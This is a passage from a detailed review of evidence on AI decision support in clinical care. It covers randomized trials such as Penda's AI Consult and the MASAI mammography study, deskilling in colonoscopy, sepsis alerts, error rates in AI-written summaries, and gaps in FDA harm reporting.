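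An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose doctors working alone correctly diagnose 40 of 100 patients with light skin and 36 of 100 with dark skin. In each group, the AI correctly diagnoses 35 of the patients the doctors would get wrong. Because the doctors' textbooks mostly showed light skin, they recognize a correct suggestion more easily on light skin, and they accept 60% of these suggestions for light skin but only 40% for dark skin. Ignoring any wrong advice they accept, they now get 61 patients right in the first group and 50 in the second, which widens the gap from 4 patients to 11.

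Both groups are better off in this example, so withdrawing the tool would hurt everyone. The problem differs from that of a model that makes care worse for one group, and it needs a different repair, such as training doctors on more images of dark skin. A fairness test of the AI alone would have missed the problem, so researchers have to measure the accuracy of the doctor's final diagnosis in each group, before and after the tool is introduced.

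### Training clinicians to judge the advice

Clinicians might use AI advice better if they practiced with an AI that sometimes fails. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, propose exposing them to AI errors in simulated emergencies, where they can learn to override bad recommendations without harming anyone. They want the training to cover three mistakes: accepting advice without enough scrutiny, consulting AI when it adds nothing, and rejecting advice that would have helped. Teaching only suspicion would make the third mistake more common. Shaikh and Eppich also say that nobody has established whether skills from such simulations carry over to clinical practice, and they call for studies that follow trainees into clinics.

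General training in AI is probably not enough. All 72 physicians in the traffic-light trial had it, and those who also saw the warnings did noticeably better.

Participants can learn which kinds of cases an AI gets wrong only if they find out the right answers. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis and found that most left out design features that foster learning. It concludes that the poor average result for teams partly reflects how researchers set up the experiments.

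Hospitals often have the same defect. A radiologist who accepts a wrong "no clot" result may never hear that the patient went to another hospital two days later. Sending confirmed diagnoses back to the clinicians who made the original decisions would be useful training and cost less than building a simulator.

### From prepared cases to patients

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than normal. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw wrong suggestions on 30% of images after the first ten, and physicians in the traffic-light trial saw errors in half their cases. Seeing that many mistakes may make people suspicious, so the experiments could understate how readily clinicians accept a rare error after a long run of correct answers. They could also overstate it, because no patient suffers if a volunteer accepts a wrong answer, and a volunteer may check less carefully than a doctor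 who has to sign the report.

Researchers also choose cases with a clear answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* selects its cases because they are unusual and instructive. Many real patients have a common illness, several illnesses at once or no confirmed diagnosis. In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant facts and left out most of the irrelevant ones. MAI-DxO had to request its information, but a simulation supplied it. In practice, clinicians can examine the patient, call a colleague or wait a day. Li and colleagues cite a dermatology study in which clinicians clearly outperformed a leading AI system by using the patient's history and other information not in the images.

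Most of the evidence is also short-term. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers usually measured performance on the immediate task and seldom measured what happened to patients. A one-hour session cannot show whether clinicians come to trust the AI more over a year, or whether they lose skills and become worse at reviewing its output.

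One trial in live care tested whether physicians copy an AI's output, as laboratory experiments predict. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely distinguish the two sets. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the model's text. The notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments had matched what they would have written anyway. Still, if physicians had followed the chatbot as closely as Dratsch and colleagues' readers followed the simulated system, the notes would probably differ wherever its advice departed from the physicians' own judgment.

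## Randomized trials in live care

A randomized trial uses chance to decide which patients or clinicians get a tool. In a large enough trial, the groups will be alike in everything except the tool, including things nobody recorded, so any difference in how patients do afterward must come from the tool or from luck. Accuracy audits have no such comparison group.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* shows how hard it is to measure the effect of alerts without random assignment. Software flagged 2,906 hospital admissions as at high risk of cardiac arrest. The researchers put patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours in one group, and everyone else in a "usual care" group. Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second. The alerts may have helped, but both groups had alerts, so the study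 compared patients whose staff responded with patients whose staff did not. Wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways. In addition, a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would be counted in the usual care group.

Researchers can randomize patients, clinicians, days or entire hospitals. Randomizing patients works badly for an advice tool, because a doctor who learns from the advice on one patient will use that knowledge on the next, who may be in the comparison group. For this reason, the best-known trial of a language model in live care randomized clinicians.

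### AI Consult and fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. In Penda's AI Consult tool, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the electronic record in the background as the officer fills it in, but the officer makes every decision. A green checkmark means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the officer may open, and a red alert opens by itself and stays until the officer acknowledges it.

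Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the AI Consult tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, graded the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounts to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14, a large effect for a tool that covers every kind of illness.

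However, the physicians graded only the notes. AI Consult prompts officers to record missing details, so it can improve a note without improving the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians graded the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had also assessed the notes during the visit. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that such a model rates highly, much as the imagined heparin pump learned to produce good blood test results.

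Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls, which only about 38% of patients answered, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a gap that could be due to chance. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%).

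The study tested a management campaign as well as software. Penda ran AI Consult for the comparison group with its alerts hidden, to count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as clinicians who couldn't see them, in 35% to 40% of visits. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The unresolved rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% lower once the campaign began.

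Two deaths, one in each group, suggest how much the tool's benefit depends on clinicians seeing its alerts and acting on them. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were not yet reliably visible. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain died after hidden alerts had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

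### The trial of treatment failure

Four days after that study ended, a trial began at 16 Penda clinics to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomized 103 clinical officers, 52 to AI Consult and 51 to the same record system without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research.

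The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians, also unaware of the group assignments, then judged each reported event.

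Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). These raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08, which means slightly higher odds of failure with AI. However, the trial's main result was an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which means lower odds of failure with AI.

This can happen when patients in the two groups are spread differently across clinics. Suppose there are two clinics, one with sicker patients. The figures are invented.

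| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The failure rate is a quarter lower with AI at each clinic but higher with AI overall, because most patients in the AI group came from the clinic where more patients do badly regardless of who sees them.

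The Penda trial was uneven in this way because it randomized officers, and officers see different numbers of patients at different clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. Differences between clinics are therefore the most likely reason for the reversal, although a few officers with unusually many failures could also have contributed.

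The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it relies heavily on the statistical model because only 196 failures were spread across 103 officers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to a slight harm. Agweyu and colleagues convert this to a range from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. With about 100 failures in each group, that imbalance could affect the result if the missing patients did worse than the rest.

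NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is a statistical model's estimate of the reduction in the odds of failure, but treatment failed for slightly more patients with AI than without it.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that reviewers found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the tool. But prescribing showed no sign of improvement in the conditions the trial examined most closely. Clinicians correctly prescribed or withheld antibiotics for 42% of patients with a fever in the AI group and 46% in the other group. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents.

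The trial may have underestimated AI Consult's effect. Because of its timing, many officers in the comparison group had probably used the tool during the earlier study. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, even before seeing any advice. If officers in the comparison group kept those habits, the measured difference between the groups would have been smaller.

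### Good advice, rarely followed in full

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with a red alert.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely or mostly 91.8%; neutral 4.0%; somewhat or clearly not 4.2% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%; partly 57.3%; not at all 23.2% |
| Was the officer's decision to follow it or not justified? | Yes 28.4%; no 71.6% |

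The weak point was how officers used the advice. They fully accepted about a fifth of it, although it was nearly always sound. In the earlier calculation, the team's gain depends mainly on how much of the model's correct advice the clinician accepts. A more accurate model could improve at most the 8% of alerts that were unsound, so Penda has more to gain from helping officers act on the alerts they already get.

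Outright refusals made up at most 232 of the 716 decisions the panel judged unjustified, so they were not the main problem. Officers followed the advice in full in 195 cases, so at least 289 of the unjustified decisions must have involved officers following only part of it. An officer might, for example, follow the easy part of an alert by adding a missing blood pressure reading but keep an unnecessary antibiotic.

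Officers may sometimes have had good reasons that the panel could not see. Korom and colleagues found that some clinicians wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, when it was awkward to change the plan. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the recommendations were seldom wrong but that she found them helpful about half the time. She also said a yellow alert led her to listen to a baby's heart and find a defect she would otherwise have missed.

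Penda could ask officers for a short reason whenever they leave a red alert unresolved. Requiring them to obey every alert would be a poor remedy, because they would then also act on the 4.2% that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate. The 2025 campaign suggests that feedback and coaching can change how officers respond, whereas the 2026 trial added no incentives to use the tool. Neither study tested whether the change in behavior made patients healthier.

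### Dividing mammograms between AI and radiologists

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different kind of teamwork, in which AI determined how much attention each mammogram would get. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. This catches more cancers than a single reading but takes a lot of time, and most of the women have no cancer.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a program called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the images without the marks.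 The radiologists had instructions to call back women in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

For every 100 women, this means 90 examinations read once and 10 read twice, or 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the AI could not clear anyone by itself. But the radiologist could see the risk score from the start, and a low score might have encouraged a quick look. When the AI underrated a cancer, no second reader was there to find it either.

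Interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next screening, are a good test of the method because a workflow that saved time by overlooking cancers would produce more of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomized 105,934 women and reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

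| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more. It did not prove a reduction, because the interval includes 1.

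The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here counts interval cancers as the ones that screening missed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. That is 76 more cancers found, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others might never have caused illness, so treating them would have been unnecessary. Later screening rounds could help distinguish the two, because early detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

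MASAI is still the best evidence here that AI can take over part of a clinical task without making the result worse, but it involved only one AI program, one make of mammography machine and one reading center in southwest Sweden. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the result may not hold for beginners, who are easier to mislead. The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but nobody recorded the women's race or ethnicity, so the trial cannot show whether the AI sent cancers to a single reader more often in some racial or ethnic groups.

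### Trials that found no benefit

A tool can do its job well without making patients better off. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested software that moves suspicious X-rays up the queue, as the image reader did with Mrs. Dunne's scan. Five English hospital trusts switched the prioritization on or off on randomly chosen days, across 93,326 X-rays.

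When AI prioritized the queue, the median time to a radiology report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days with or without prioritization, and the time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference chance could easily explain. Saving 13 hours on the report makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a scan. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers read X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues advise against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting.

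The trial also suggested that the software could be useful as a second reader. Of 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the radiology report called normal and the AI called abnormal. Their diagnosis took a median of 106 days, compared with 38 when both called it abnormal. Checking every disagreement would take a lot of work, though. Experts reviewed 26,505 of them and found nothing that required action in 81%.

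Keim‐Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark reported another null result in 2026, from a heart ward that displayed patients' changing risk of deterioration on a screen. The trial covered 10,422 hospital visits and did not require staff to respond to the display. The display did not reduce deaths, emergency transfers to intensive care or other serious events. Staff also undermined the randomization by moving 11% of patients into or out of beds with the display, and sicker patients tended to move into those beds. The analysis excluded these patients' data after they moved, so it lost information about some of the people for whom a warning might have mattered most.

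Decision support software for chronic kidney disease also did not improve doctors' behavior or patients' outcomes in a trial at 30 primary care centers, according to HealthDay's *Clinical decision support system does not improve CKD outcomes* (2026). Kidney specialists had trained both groups of doctors, so the software may have had less to add.

Results for stroke were more encouraging. Zhang, Ding and Jing (2026), in *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality*, randomized 77 Chinese hospitals with 21,603 patients. Randomizing whole hospitals keeps colleagues from sharing the tool's advice across groups. BMJ Group reports that the researchers see the system as an efficient way to improve care and prognosis, particularly where resources are scarce. Stroke may suit this kind of software better than primary care because it is a single disease with well-defined treatments.

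### How many patients it takes to detect a rare harm

None of these trials showed that a tool made patients significantly worse off. For rare harms this is weak reassurance, because a trial needs a great many patients to detect them. If the harm affects a share *p* of patients without the tool and *q* with it, the number needed in each group is approximately:

7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

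The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial that randomizes clinicians needs more patients because each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information, since their outcomes tend to be similar. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5.

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Total patients, if randomized individually | Total patients, if clinicians are randomized |
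|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 71,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | 157,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 471,000 | 706,000 |

The first row shows the effect the Penda trial was designed to detect, a halving of treatment failure. The trial's target of 9,000 patients also allowed for dropouts. Hospital admission or death, the outcomes that matter most, occurred in only 0.3% of the AI group and 0.4% of the other group. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

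Even MASAI was barely large enough for its purpose. It ruled out a 20% increase in interval cancers partly because the AI group happened to have fewer of them. If the two groups had had the same number, the confidence interval would have reached about 1.34, too high to rule out that increase.

Reviewers attributed none of the serious events in the trial to AI Consult. The trial's abstract and NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) both describe the tool as safe. But a harm that does not occur in *n* patients could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), which is 1 in 1,560 for the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm at that rate would affect about 250 patients annually. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the lack of a difference between the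 groups is not evidence of equal safety.

Harms that fall on one group of patients are harder still to detect. If a tool endangers only a group that makes up a tenth of patients, a trial of the general population needs ten times as many people as a trial of that group alone. Only 136 of the patients in the Penda analysis were over 55. At the trial's overall failure rate, about three of them would have had a treatment failure, far too few to tell whether AI Consult helps or harms older people.

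## Observation of routine use and reports of harm

Hospitals that use a tool every day treat far more patients with it than any trial enrolls, and they use it long enough for clinicians' habits to change. Their records are therefore the main source of evidence on slow or rare harms. But without random assignment, a change in results could be due to something else that changed around the time the hospital adopted the tool.

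### Colonoscopy on days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates tend to get fewer bowel cancers later.

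*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centers were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centers introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

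Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A lapse in attention is more plausible than a loss of knowledge, since doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. If the cause is inattention, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, and the doctors might recover quickly.

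There are also explanations unrelated to AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, counting those done with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. With more patients, doctors may have spent less time on each, and the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

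The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, but age alone explains little of the drop in adenoma detection. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole drop. Unrecorded differences between patients could matter more, because the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to days without AI.

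On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas. Or perhaps the doctors' own detection had fallen so far that the software could not make up for it. In that case, a randomized trial at these centers would have shown an increase from 22.4% without AI to 25.3% with it, even though both rates were below the doctors' original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some published trials overstate the benefit of AI for this reason.

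The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, although these numbers are too small for us to be sure.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a study of 13 Norwegian doctors who did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

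| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group got significantly worse after losing the AI, which is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the fall seen in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the third phase, and what they learned could have hidden a loss.

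Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study counts against this explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a center that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years, so its doctors also worked both with and without it. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the research team included developers of the AI.

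In the same Japanese data, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI, and they also found more large adenomas. A letter about these data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, the adenoma detection rate is a poor proxy for preventing cancer, because software can raise it by finding tiny growths. But the patients examined in rooms without AI may already have been more likely to have cancer, because the researchers could match the two groups only on recorded characteristics. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), no randomized trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces bowel cancer.

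Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seem less likely than the Polish result alone did. They do not settle whether doctors pay less attention on days when the AI is off. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, said more research was needed to confirm the effect. All three studies concern the same visual task, so they cannot show how years of asking a language model affect a junior doctor's diagnostic reasoning.

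### A sepsis alert before and after clinicians could see it

Audits found that version 2 of Epic's sepsis model often flags patients before clinicians react, but they did not measure whether its alerts help. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (May 2026) compared hospital encounters from before one health system began showing clinicians the model's output (86,884) with those from the four months afterward (14,254).

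The researchers trained statistical models on data from the earlier patients, then used the models to estimate how the later patients would have done without the alerts. This adjusts for recorded differences between the two groups.

| | Expected without the alerts | Observed with the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Died in the hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Received antibiotics | 47.04% | 43.52% |
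| Harm from overtreatment ("false positive harm") | 41.68% | 37.72% |

The study also found no evidence of more harm from delayed treatment. It concludes that the model had a positive net benefit and was safe and effective.

The drop in deaths is too large to credit to the alerts with any confidence. There were about 87 fewer deaths than expected among the 14,254 encounters. If 2.9% of these encounters involved sepsis, as in Dutta and colleagues' audit in Boston, there were about 413 patients with sepsis, and the alerts would have had to save one in five of them. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024), an earlier before-and-after study of a different sepsis alert, covered 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments and found that deaths fell by 1.9 percentage points, or about one patient in 53.

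The two periods also differed in ways that may have nothing to do with the alerts. The earlier one included a full winter, when respiratory infections are common, while the later one ended on December 26. The number of encounters per day fell from about 195 to 111, so the later data may have covered different wards or kinds of patients. Sepsis became less common, which could mean the later patients were healthier. The fall in antibiotic use is surprising, since a sepsis alert prompts doctors to consider antibiotics. Low scores may have reassured some doctors, but a separate campaign against unnecessary antibiotics would produce the same pattern.

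The study is still useful evidence against the fear that a model with so many false alarms would lead a hospital to give many more unnecessary antibiotics. A large increase would probably have been visible despite these problems.

### Alert fatigue in practice

A study of one alert can miss its effect on the others. In a 2017 study of 112 primary care clinicians, Ancker and colleagues used more than three years of records to test two explanations of alert fatigue: that clinicians get overloaded, and that they gradually become numb to an alert they have seen many times. The software was the older, rule-based kind.

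The results favored overload as the explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received during the same visit, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This study was also observational, and visits with many reminders involve sicker patients, whose doctors may have good reasons to postpone some reminders.

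If overload is the main cause, each new alert makes staff more likely to ignore other alerts, and an evaluation of the new alert alone will not detect this. Suppose a hospital adds a sepsis alert and nurses respond to it well but ignore more warnings about falls. The alert would look successful in a study that counts only sepsis deaths.

### Errors in AI-written notes and summaries

When a patient has hundreds of notes, a doctor may read an AI summary instead. An August 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, evaluated a summary tool built into Epic's record software at seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers broke 671 summaries into 40,452 separate statements and used an automated detector to check for invented ones. It flagged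 11.79%, or about seven per summary.

The 5.8% figure does not measure how many important facts the tool left out, because many hospital notes are routine or copied from earlier ones and a good summary might draw on a small share of them. The detector agreed with physicians on 97% of facts, but that check covered only five summaries.

When the tool summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. Of the clinicians surveyed, 45.9% were comfortable relying on its output with little verification. That share is worryingly high for a tool that may invent one fact in eight, though Yesil Science interprets it as a sign of skepticism.

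Error rates for such tools vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025) reports invented content in 1.47% of sentences in AI-written consultation notes. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, which sells such software. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith et al., 2025) reports invented content in 42% of summaries by GPT-4, now an old model. These results are closer than they look, because if 1.47% of sentences contain an invention and the errors are independent, a 36-sentence note has a 41% chance of containing at least one.

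Most of these errors would do little damage. Kornblith and colleagues rated potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse. But 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information, and omissions are harder for a doctor to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Review by a doctor catches only some of these mistakes. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries of hospital stays that started as AI drafts with ones that physicians wrote, in a pilot covering 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. Residents changed less of the AI drafts, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Light editing was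 therefore not a sign of quality in this pilot. Raj Ratwani, who directs a safety research center at the US health system MedStar, reported a similar problem in simulations where physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it, he said at an event covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026).

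Doctors' own notes are also flawed, so AI errors should be compared with theirs. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in which AI drafts reduced safety risks compared with the incomplete summaries that rushed doctors often write. The London and New York results may both be right, because an AI draft can be more complete than a rushed doctor's summary and still contain more false statements.

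### Device reports and recalls

Manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals have narrower reporting duties, and clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The agency publishes the reports in a database.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The same device can be reported for a cracked casing or a missed tumor, so the number of reports about AI devices is a poor measure of problems with the AI itself.

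Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analyzed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021. Most concerned problems with the device, especially with the data or images it received. Only 7%, about 19 reports, concerned how people used it, but these were about four times as likely to involve patient harm. The number is small, and people may be more likely to report a misunderstanding once it has hurt somebody. Still, the finding suggests that looking only for software faults would miss some of the most serious events.

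Recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, are a second source of evidence. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. Early recalls may mean that the devices were inadequately tested before sale, or that companies watch new products closely and fix them quickly.

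### Why reports undercount harm

A clinician can report an AI error only if she knows AI was involved. If a summary omits Mrs. Dunne's kidney disease and a doctor then prescribes too much blood thinner, the incident report will probably describe a prescribing error. Ratwani warned that frontline staff may blame AI errors on something else, and called MedStar's own reporting option for AI problems "a weak solution," according to Healthcare Innovation. Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI governance at Duke Health, said many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system.

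Some harms go unreported because no one notices them. When an alert fails to go off, the nurse sees an ordinary quiet screen. Misaligned objectives and demographic bias are also easy to miss because they may be visible only across many patients. Patients whom the cost-based care program passed over would not have known to complain, and a doctor who saw one of them would have had no reason to suspect the algorithm. Only an audit of nearly 50,000 records revealed the problem.

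The FDA's database also covers only medical devices, and much of the software that writes notes and summaries has never gone through device review. If such software adds a nonexistent allergy to a discharge summary, the error may therefore be recorded only in the hospital's internal records, if at all.

Even a complete count of harms would not give a rate, because nobody reports the uses that went well. Suppose one tool has 40 reports after use on 10 million patients, and another has four after use on 10,000. The second has 100 times as many reports per patient. For this reason, the FDA warns against using its database to calculate or compare rates. A rise in reports after a hospital trains its staff to recognize AI errors may also reflect better reporting rather than more dangerous tools.

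### Practice Fusion's paid opioid alerts

A criminal investigation revealed the best-documented case of a company deliberately setting a misaligned objective. Practice Fusion, a US company that supplied electronic records to doctors' offices, used rule-based software, not machine learning, to show alerts when a patient met certain conditions.

In January 2020, Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations. It admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for using its software to influence prescribing. The opioid maker paid nearly $1 million for the pain alert. Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty later that year to charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

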